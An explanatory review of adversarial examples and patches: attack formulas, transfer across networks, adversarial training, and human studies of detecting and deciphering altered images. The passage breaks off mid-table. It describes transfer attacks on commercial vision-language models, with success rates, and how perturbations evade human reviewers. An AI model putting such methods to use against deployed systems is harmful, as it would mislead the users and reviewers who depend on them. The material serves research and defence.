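# How adversarial examples and patches affect people and neural networks

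## What adversarial examples and patches are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph, too faint for people to notice, makes a neural network classify the image as a gibbon with high confidence. Other adversarial examples are easy to see. A printed sticker on a table next to a banana can make a network classify the scene as a toaster.

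Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a slow search to find the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give it a label they had chosen, and they got AlexNet, a leading network at the time, to label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single quick calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which is also the source of the panda example. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the toaster sticker in *Adversarial Patch*, where they no longer tried to hide the change. The networks in these papers are long obsolete, but researchers in 2026 still pose the problem in much the same way.

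### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue, that usually range from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a network that turns these numbers into a probability for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, so experimenters who want a single "dog" score have to combine the breeds. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that any change to the image, even making one pixel slightly redder, shifts the probabilities a little. An attack combines many small changes that all shift the probabilities in the same direction.

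A detector locates objects as well as classifying them. It draws boxes around parts of a scene and gives each box a class and a confidence score, and the software then drops every box that scores below a threshold. Unlike a classifier, which always gives an answer, a detector can return nothing. If the threshold is 0.5 and the box around a truck scores 0.45, the truck is missing from the output. A hiding attack is an alteration that makes a detector miss an object that is there. A false-target attack makes a model report an object that is not there, or the wrong kind of object. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects but also lets through more false ones.

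### Why the definition turns on the mistake

Many papers include invisibility in the definition of an adversarial example, which does little harm in work on networks alone. Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations "imperceptible". *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states more cautiously that people miss the change "in many cases". Recent papers still include similar conditions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes attacks as perturbations imperceptible to humans, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) asks for an input that looks natural.

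Two ways of defining adversarial examples settle whether they affect people before anyone has run an experiment. The first requires the change to the image to be imperceptible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that no adversarial example could then exist for people, because an image that changes what a person reports has changed what that person perceives. A change might tip a guess without anyone noticing it, but the definition would still exclude every stronger effect. The second defines adversarial examples as images on which the model departs from human judgment. It fails in a similar way, since people cannot depart from their own judgment.

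Elsayed and colleagues adopted the definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. To apply it, they had to decide what counts as a mistake. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on human judgment, but a perturbed photograph has no such independent standard, because it no longer exactly records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the clean image, and assumed that a small perturbation does not change the true class. This works when the people being tested see the image only briefly, since others can look at it for longer and confirm that it still shows a cat, for example. If the people being tested have unlimited time, they are no better or worse placed to judge the image than the people who set the standard. The researchers concede that such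 experiments would need a better source of truth than labelling by eye.

### The attack formula

Call the original image *x*, the perturbation *δ* and the wrong class that the attacker wants *t*. The standard problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log P(t \mid x+\delta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

*P*(*t* | *x* + *δ*) is the probability that the classifier gives to *t* when it receives the altered image. The term with the double bars is the largest change to any single number in the image, and *ε*, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other pixel value can also change by up to 8. Salvatore and colleagues use 8, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Experiments on people have used budgets from 2 to 40. Papers that scale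 pixel values from 0 to 1 write a budget of 8 as 8/255, or about 0.03. A bigger budget makes a misclassification more likely and the change easier for a person to spot, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

To find a good *δ*, the attacker uses the gradient: a list, with one entry for every number in the image, of how fast the model's output would change if that number went up slightly. OpenAI's illustration is a picture that a network rates 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. The gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel so that "cat" gains. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues looks only at the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in one go. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets its two versions side by side:

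$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big) \qquad\qquad x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, which is large when the network gives a label little probability. The version on the left is an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label *y* and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. The version on the right is a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for one particular wrong label *t*, as in the ostrich examples.

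A gradient is accurate only near the image the attacker computed it for, so stronger attacks take small steps and recompute it at each one. Elsayed and colleagues moved pixels by 2 levels per step and pulled back any that had changed by more than their budget of 32 levels, so a pixel needed at least 16 steps to reach the limit.

The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations calculated to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero with a typical pixel change about one-sixteenth as large.

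Researchers measure a network's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks and count the images the network still gets right. The true figure may be lower. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary network had 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8.

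### Transfer

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires access to the model's internal parameters. Attackers without that access can send images to the model, train a substitute on the labels it returns, and make adversarial examples against the substitute. OpenAI reported that the defended model very often misclassifies these examples too. An adversarial example's success against a system other than the one it was made on is called transfer.

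When Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, they also found that examples made for one network could fool another. They made adversarial digits for each of six small models and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. For two similar networks with two hidden layers each, examples made on the larger caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller, and examples made on the smaller caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger. Larger random noise caused no errors in either, so even the 6.6% rate is evidence that the two networks shared some weakness.

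Optimising against many models at once makes transfer much more reliable. Elsayed and colleagues credit this finding to Liu and colleagues (2016), who showed that an image made to fool five models is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues combined ten networks by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which drops sharply if even one network gives the target class a very low probability. If nine networks give it a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it one in a million, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is only about 0.23. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network therefore scores poorly. Perturbations that score well presumably exploit something the networks share, and a network outside the group is likely to share some of it. For their main test, Elsayed and colleagues kept only images that fooled all ten. Across their conditions, the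 attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two further networks that had not been used to make the images.

Adversarial images for people have to rely on transfer, because nobody has the parameters of a brain or can compute its gradient. An experimenter has to make the image on networks and then show it to a person. Elsayed and colleagues had a hint that this might work, because some images made to fool networks under many conditions had begun to look like their targets. For example, a picture of a cat altered so that networks would classify it as a computer had gained computer-like features, and the toaster sticker looks somewhat like a toaster.

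### Patches

An adversarial perturbation usually makes small changes across a whole image and is tailored to that image. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area. The attacker can change the pixels in that area by any amount, and only the patch's size is limited.

Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any scene, so they optimised it over many scenes at once:

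$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\ell,\,\tau}\big[\log P\big(t \mid A(p,x,\ell,\tau)\big)\big]$$

*A* is the operation that pastes the patch *p* into image *x* at location *ℓ* after a transformation *τ*, such as a rotation or a change of size. 𝔼 is the average over random draws of the image, location and transformation. Because the optimisation uses many backgrounds, the finished patch cannot depend on any one of them, and an attacker can print it without knowing where it will be placed. In the demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. The researchers also optimised a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. It worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster, but had to cover more of the image than a patch made with full access to the attacked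 network.

According to Brown and colleagues, the patch works because a classifier can give only one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If so, a toaster patch placed in front of an object detector should make it detect a toaster that isn't there but still draw a box around the banana. Brown and colleagues expected this result but did not test it. To hide the banana, an attacker would have to optimise the patch to lower the detector's score for the banana.

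They also didn't mind if people noticed the patch, because many systems run without a reviewer, a person who checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. They suggested that even someone who sees the patch may take it for art.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked images. This produces a robust model, whose answers change less often under small perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on clean and adversarial digits, its error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attack was large and could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels out of 255. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the robust model was wrong,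 its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Adversarially trained networks can still be fooled by images made to fool other networks. Elsayed and colleagues tested their images on two networks that had not been used to make them, and the one that had gone through adversarial training fared no better than the other. Robustness has improved since then, but only to a limited extent. Salvatore and colleagues judge that after a decade of work networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision", then narrow the claim to say that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. These claims differ because an image made to fool a network tests a person only indirectly.

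### Forced choice and chance level

Experimenters can read a network's probabilities directly, but a person gives only answers, and someone shown a faintly altered picture of a cat will nearly always answer "cat". Experimenters therefore often use a forced choice, in which the person must pick one of the offered answers. Guesses are then right at a known rate, called the chance level, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Over enough trials, experimenters can measure even a small departure from that level.

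Elsayed and colleagues used the format to test whether perturbations influence people. They might perturb a picture of an airplane towards "dog", show it briefly and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Neither answer is right, so if the perturbation has no effect on people, they will pick "dog" half the time. If they reliably pick it more often than that, the perturbation has influenced them. The format cannot establish that anyone saw a dog, because "airplane" was not an option.

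## Spotting an altered image, and guessing the machine's mistake

A person looking at an adversarial example may notice that someone has altered the image, may guess how the machine classified it, or may be fooled too and name the object wrongly. Papers often fail to distinguish these responses, but none of them implies the others. Suppose a handwritten 4 has enough stray pixels that a network classifies it as a 7. Someone can see that the digit is damaged, still read it as a 4, and have no idea that the network classified it as a 7. On learning that the network did not classify it as a 4, the same person might look again and guess 7, without ever having misread the digit. When a network classifies a panda as a gibbon, people notice no alteration and could hardly guess the network's label, but they name the animal correctly. People who see a perturbed cat for a fraction of a second, as in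 the next section's experiments, may answer "dog" before they have had time to notice any change.

### Noticing, and the false-alarm rate

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two small tests of whether people notice its attack, M-Attack-V2. This is a transfer attack on large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The attacker alters a picture until several openly available networks represent it much as they represent a different, target picture, then sends the altered picture to a commercial model. At a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 60% against GPT-6 Astra. Another model judged success by whether the answer matched the target picture.

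In the first test, participants looked at 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Zhao and colleagues infer that 58% of the pictures altered at the larger budget get past people who know what to look for.

A hit rate of 42% is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean pictures that people flag. Someone who flagged every picture would score 100%, and someone who flagged 42% of the pictures at random would score about 42%. Participants correctly passed 98% of the clean pictures in the test at 16 and 93.1% in the test at 8, so their false-alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%. At the larger budget, people seldom flagged a picture, but about 95% of their flags were right. At the smaller budget, one flag in five was on a clean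 picture.

Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of such tests, combines the two rates into one measure of how well people tell altered pictures from clean ones:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, in standard deviations. People who cannot tell the pictures apart have a *d′* of zero, however many pictures they flag. The averages above give a *d′* of about 1.85 at a budget of 16 and 0.88 at a budget of 8, though these values are rough because they come from group averages. When the budget dropped from 16 to 8, the hit rate fell by a third, but *d′* fell by about half.

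False alarms matter even more outside an experiment, where altered images are presumably rare. Suppose a reviewer looks at 10,000 pictures, 10 of which an attacker has altered at a budget of 8. At the rates Zhao and colleagues measured, the reviewer would flag about 3 of the 10 altered pictures and about 690 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 250 would be right. At a budget of 16, the reviewer would catch 4 of the 10 and raise 200 false alarms. A working reviewer would probably flag fewer pictures than a participant who expects altered ones, but would then catch fewer altered pictures as well as raise fewer false alarms.

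A smaller budget also lowers the attack's success rate against some models. When Zhao and colleagues compared budgets, M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 8 still succeeded 98% of the time against Grok 4.7, but only 44% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. With a budget of 4, it succeeded at most 20% of the time against the GPT-6 models.

Their second test compared four attacks, all at a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 altered pictures, believing that exactly half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick 20, the four percentages had to average 50%, so a low figure for one attack partly reflects how conspicuous the others were. The test therefore ranks the attacks but gives no detection rate for any of them, and it gives no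 false-alarm rate because the set had no clean pictures.

### Recoloured and redrawn images

An attacker can also drop the limit on pixel changes and alter the image in ways that look natural, such as recolouring a wall or redrawing a background. The inventors of such attacks have generally claimed that people don't notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people and found that none went unnoticed.

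The design was more careful than most. Volunteers took a colour-vision test, read a page of advice on what altered photographs look like, and then had to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six extra items tested whether they were paying attention. Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the pictures on the same scale, to see whether it could replace the participants at lower cost. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step.

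| Attack | What it changes | Success against the network | People's mean rating, altered | People's mean rating, real | Altered pictures GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | Colours of some regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of many regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Mostly background edges and textures | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
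| AdvPP | Sharper edges, deformed background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | Redraws the whole picture | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test instead of the usual test for a difference, which can miss a real difference if the study is too small. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if they could show that its pictures' mean rating was within 0.2 points of the mean for real ones. No attack met this standard, and the closest, AdvPP, had a gap of 1.1 points.

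Participants had several advantages that a busy reviewer would lack. They had just read what to look for, half of what they saw was altered, and the researchers had excluded people who did badly in practice. In the ACA experiment, 28 people failed the practice pairs and 50 had their ratings counted. The attacks also targeted an adversarially trained network, which may have required cruder changes than a standard network would. A mean rating can't be converted into a hit rate, because −0.52 could come from many people who were mildly suspicious or a few who were certain.

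The real photographs received average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 in the four groups that saw the more obvious alterations, but only 0.72 in the ACA group and 0.59 in the AdvPP group. Those two groups also took about 23 minutes on average, while the others took 18 or 19. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect, with false alarms rising from 2% to 6.9% at the smaller budget. Subtle attacks seem to slow reviewers down and make them trust even unaltered images less.

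Neither GPT-4o nor standard image-quality formulas can replace human raters for an attacker who wants to know whether people will notice an alteration. GPT-4o did well on the four attacks that people spotted most easily. It flagged about nine in ten of their pictures and gave 95.8% of real photographs a positive rating, so its false-alarm rate was at most 4.2%. But it missed most of the AdvPP pictures, rating them 0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52. The formulas did worse. Combined, they ranked Natural Color Fool first of the six attacks, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered.

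### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out a machine's mistake from the image. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed them pictures that had produced such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer. They ran eight experiments, with 200 recruits in each of the first seven and 400 in the last.

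Five of the eight used "fooling images", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published in 2015. An evolutionary algorithm built these by changing patterns at random and keeping the ones that a network classified most confidently. It didn't start from a photograph, so there is no alteration to notice. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel.

The table gives the results. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people, and how many images, did better than chance. The mean agreement (the share of answers that matched the machine's) comes from a reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020).

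| Experiment | Images and task | Chance | Mean agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | Same images: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | Same images: choose from all 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | As 3a, but asked "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
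| 4 | 8 images like television static: find the one that fits a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits: choose the machine's digit, with the true one ruled out | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noisy patch in one corner: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 textured 3D objects: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

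The 74% agreement in Experiment 1 is the best-known result, but Zhou and Firestone recognized that it might not mean much. If the alternative to "bagel" is "pinwheel", anyone can pick "bagel" for a golden blob because bagels are that colour. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random alternative with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell to 62%, still above chance. Experiment 3a offered all 48 labels at once.

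In Experiment 3b, the instructions no longer mentioned the machine and asked people to label the picture themselves. Mean agreement hardly changed (10.0% against 10.1%), so trying to think like a machine evidently didn't help. In both versions, people were probably looking for the label that fitted best.

Experiment 4 used images that their makers had called unrecognisable to people. Participants saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and chose among eight squares of coloured static. They improved as they went along, which Zhou and Firestone take as a hint that training could help. But some of the improvement may have come from elimination, because the same eight squares stayed on the screen throughout and participants could rule out those already used.

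The remaining experiments used real alterations of recognisable things. In Experiment 5, the attack changed up to 14% of a digit's pixels, and people correctly guessed the machine's wrong digit 16% of the time. The corner patches in Experiment 6 covered about 2% of a photograph, yet agreement with the machine was 73%. The inventors of that attack noticed that the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target, much as the toaster sticker looks like a toaster. In Experiment 7, textures on rendered 3D objects made a network misclassify them from several angles, for example an orange as a power drill, and agreement was 60%.

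Participants in these tests could guess the machine's answer without being fooled by the image. In Experiment 5 the instructions ruled out the true digit, so participants could answer "7" while still seeing a clear 4. Even in Experiment 3b they had to choose one of the 48 labels and could not answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the images. They distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither the classifier nor the participants could express this difference, because both had to pick a label from a list.

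Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks rely on some of the same features when they match an image to a label. They don't extend this to every attack, and doubt that people could find the gibbon in the panda photograph even in a forced choice. Their "knowable noise" conjecture is that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target if the changes are visible, the attack works across different systems and viewing conditions, and the system under attack recognises ordinary images about as well as people do.

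### How 90% and 10% can both be right

In Experiments 3a and 3b, people gave the machine's answer about 10% of the time. Readers will probably expect a much higher rate, because Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues traced the difference between the two figures to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement.

Each participant labelled 48 images, choosing from 48 labels. Someone guessing blindly would match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the machine if they matched it at least twice. They also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. A participant who matched the machine on 2 images therefore counted as much as one who matched it on all 48.

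Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would do under this rule. The probability that a blind guesser matches the machine on exactly *k* images is

$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

Someone guessing at random has a 37.2% chance of matching the machine on exactly one image, an 18.6% chance of matching it on two and about a 6% chance of matching it on three. About 26% of random guessers would have two or more matches, and counting half of those with exactly one match adds another 19%. Random guessing would therefore show 45% of people "agreeing" with the machine, compared with the reported 88% and 90%. The real participants matched the machine on slightly fewer than 5 of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half the images or more.

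Both percentages are correct. The 90% is good evidence that the effect is real and doesn't come from a few good guessers. Zhou and Firestone had a reason to report it, since raw accuracy also depends on how hard people try and how long they look. The 10% gives the size of the effect, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. It is five times the chance level, but people still disagree with the machine nine times out of ten.

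Agreement also varied widely between images. A few fooling images depict the target, and most participants could see that the one networks classify as a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence. Others share a feature with the target, such as the repeated rectangles in the "computer keyboard" image. Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, about twice as many as Zhou and Firestone did, probably because Dujmović's team counted agreement as above chance only if the difference was statistically significant. In Experiment 3a, people's most common choice differed from the machine's label for three-quarters of the images. People could still narrow down the possibilities, since the machine's label came ninth of the 48 on average in their order of preference, and guessing would have put it near the middle.

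### Choosing the wrong answers

If people are only narrowing down the possibilities, they should do well when the wrong answers are obviously wrong and badly when the wrong answers are plausible. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images and four options for each. For example, networks classify an image containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. In the harder version, the other options for that image were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which might all show such a curve. Across the ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time in this version, when chance was 25%. When the wrong answers were drawn at random from Zhou and Firestone's labels, agreement on the same images was 49.8%. The network's options had been all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including lighters and lamps, and it had given its label more than 99% confidence.

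A forced choice measures how well an image fits one label compared with the others on offer, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a fixed property of the images or of people. The researchers picked plausible rival labels by eye to make the task hard, while random labels make it easy. The plausible labels are closer to the network's situation, though, because the network has to reject them too.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. In a second experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, 100 people looked at five fooling images for each of ten classes and picked the images most and least like the class. Networks classified both kinds of image with the same confidence. New participants scored well above chance on the images that looked most like their class, and below chance on those that looked least like it. If networks had learned human-like representations of even these few classes,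 people should have agreed with them across all the images of a class.

Participants performed exactly at chance on noise-like images made to fool a network that reads digits. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static. They started from random pixels and applied repeated gradient steps, like those described in the previous section, until AlexNet or another network, ResNet-18, was over 99% confident. When people had to choose which of three such images contained a given object, they performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone got a different result with static, and one likely reason is that they used images made by a different method. Their evolved static sometimes has a faint object near the centre.

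In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested transfer with 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. If shared features explain why an image fools many networks, people might pick up on those features too. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were plausible. With plausible alternatives, a person and a network gave the same answer about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed over 90% of the time. The low score is not very surprising, because the machine's label was competing with labels based on what 20 other people had written when they saw the images. But the result does count against a strong reading of the knowable-noise conjecture, because a visible image can fool nearly every network in a group and still suggest something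 else to people.

Zhou and Firestone argue that people may fail to decipher some images because of the limits of their eyesight. Some perturbations are too faint to change any pixel on a monitor, so they tell us little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues agree that acuity plays some part, but they do not accept that it explains the main difference between people and networks. The same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they could not, and other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

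### What a reviewer could do with each

A reviewer usually sees the machine's answer next to the image, so doesn't need to guess it. The skill that Zhou and Firestone measured would instead help the reviewer work out why the machine gave a strange answer. A reviewer who reads "toaster" and then spots a toaster-like sticker on the table has good reason to suspect an attack and to distrust other pictures of the same table. This should work best for patches, which often resemble their targets, and hardly at all for faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone also propose that developers have people screen candidate adversarial images when testing a model before deployment, since nobody could tell in advance which images people would be able to decipher.

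Spotting an altered image is more useful than guessing the machine's mistake, because a reviewer who sees signs of tampering can set the image aside without knowing what it shows. This matters most when the content is hard to judge, as medical scans are even for specialists. But spotting the tampering only helps if the reviewer acts on the suspicion. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, sometimes remarked on suspicious marks in an altered image, inspected them, and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

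A reviewer helps most by naming the object correctly. Someone who sees a panda can overrule "gibbon" without noticing any change to the photograph or knowing how the attack works, so this check can work even when people rarely notice alterations, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. But the reviewer has to look at the image itself. After a successful hiding attack, the detector shows no box or odd label for the hidden object, so a reviewer who checks only the detector's output will not see that an object was missed.

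## People shown an image for a fraction of a second

People who can look at the panda photograph for as long as they like name the animal correctly. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people do as well when they see a perturbed photograph for about a sixteenth of a second. The perturbations made people answer wrongly more often, though people were still far harder to fool than networks. When both answer choices were wrong, the perturbations influenced which one people picked.

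### Why the exposure is so short

Given a second or two, nearly everyone can tell a cat from a dog, so a perturbation could make the decision slightly harder without changing anyone's answer. A short exposure lowers accuracy enough for a slight effect to show up. If a perturbation weakens the evidence for "cat" by 0.3 standard deviations, on the same normal curve that gives *d′*, then 75% accuracy falls to about 65%. The same perturbation lowers 99% accuracy only to about 98%, and an experimenter would need thousands of trials to notice the change.

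In *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), 54 people saw unaltered photographs for between 50 and 800 milliseconds and chose between two answers. Even with these photographs, they were right more often when they saw them for longer.

The other reason for a short exposure is to limit feedback in the brain. In what is called the feedforward pass, signals from the eye travel through a series of visual areas that respond to increasingly complex features. The networks in the experiment had only a feedforward pass, from the pixels to the answer. The visual cortex also has feedback connections, which carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones and outnumber the feedforward connections many times over. A first impression of an animal might, for example, guide a closer analysis of its ears. Feedback takes time, so if the image disappears quickly enough, people presumably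 have to rely mostly on the feedforward pass, which should make them more like the networks.

The visual system keeps processing an image for a while after it leaves the screen. To interrupt this, experimenters immediately show a mask, usually a high-contrast random pattern. By the time feedback about the image reaches the early visual areas, they are already responding to the mask. The short exposure also gives the eyes no time to move to another part of the image.

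Elsayed and colleagues present the idea that brief viewing limits feedback in the brain as something researchers believe. They didn't record brain activity, so they couldn't check how much feedback took place. Exposure times vary widely between studies. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder* (2016) used exposures of 25 and then 12.5 milliseconds, followed by masks. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) showed people three images at once for 800 milliseconds, and limited the time for the same reason, "to mimic the feedforward processes" of networks. But 800 milliseconds is long enough for several eye movements and probably for plenty of feedback. The exposure in the 2018 experiment, 63 milliseconds followed by masks, is much easier to defend, though nobody knows exactly when the feedforward pass ends.

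### Making the images

The researchers combined ImageNet's narrow classes into six familiar ones and arranged them in three pairs: cats and dogs (pets), spiders and snakes (hazards), and broccoli and cabbage (vegetables). They removed photographs that people might classify by colour or brightness alone. For example, they excluded pictures with large green lawns because almost all of them showed dogs.

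They then squeezed each photograph's pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, to leave room for the changes, and attacked ten networks together with a budget of 32, using the method described in the first section. They scaled up any smaller perturbation so that the largest change in every image was 32. That is nearly a fifth of the range, and the researchers intended it to be large enough for people to notice.

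They also gave each network an extra first layer that imitates the blur of the retina. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, whereas a network receives every part of the image equally sharp. The layer works out how far each point lies from the viewer's line of sight:

$$\theta = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c}{d}\right)$$

Here *c* is the point's distance from the centre of the picture and *d* is the distance from the viewer to the screen. Participants sat 61 cm from a picture about 15 cm wide, so its corners were roughly 10 degrees from the centre. The researchers used measurements from macaque monkeys to estimate the finest detail an eye can resolve at each angle, and the layer blurred away anything finer. Without the layer, an attack could have fooled the networks with fine patterns near the edges of the picture that participants couldn't see. The attacker can compute the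 gradient through the blur, so the attack tends to produce changes that survive it.

This precaution may not have mattered much. Veerabadran and colleagues used the layer again in later experiments and did not find that it reliably made people more susceptible.

### What a participant saw

The 38 participants worked at the researchers' institute but not on their projects. They began with practice trials, in which the picture stayed up longer and they were told whether they had answered correctly.

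In the real trials, a cross appeared for half a second to a second to fix the participant's gaze. The picture followed for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then ten masks for 20 milliseconds each. The participant pressed one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog", no later than a little over two seconds after the last mask. The researchers checked the screen's timing with a light sensor, and it was accurate to within 4 milliseconds. Each participant completed between 140 and 950 trials, and each session used only one pair of classes.

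The pictures came in four kinds.

| Condition | Example in a session on pets | Budget | Is a correct answer on offer? | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | None | Yes | Measures how often people err because the exposure is short |
| Perturbed | A cat altered so that networks answer "dog" | 32 | Yes | Tests whether the perturbation causes more errors |
| Flipped | The same cat with the same perturbation upside down | 32 | Yes | Tests whether any pattern of this strength would cause as many errors |
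| Neither class | An airplane altered towards "dog" or "cat" | 40 | No | Tests whether the perturbation steers people to the attacker's target |

If people make more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, the perturbation may simply have made the pictures harder to see. The flipped condition is meant to test this. Turning the perturbation upside down keeps its strength and texture the same, but its lines no longer fall on the matching parts of the cat. If people do worse with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, its alignment with the picture must matter.

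When the picture shows neither class, people face the forced choice described in the first section, and those with no reason to prefer the target pick it half the time. The researchers altered half of these pictures towards each class, so poor image quality or a habit of answering "dog" when in doubt wouldn't change that rate. They also raised the budget to 40 for these pictures and required each one to fool at least seven of the ten networks, instead of all ten.

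### Results for networks and people

The researchers first tested the pictures on the two networks they had kept out of the attack, ResNet V2 50 and an adversarially trained Inception V3. These results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*.

| Network and measure | Pets | Hazards | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50: correct on clean pictures | 99% | 98% | 96% |
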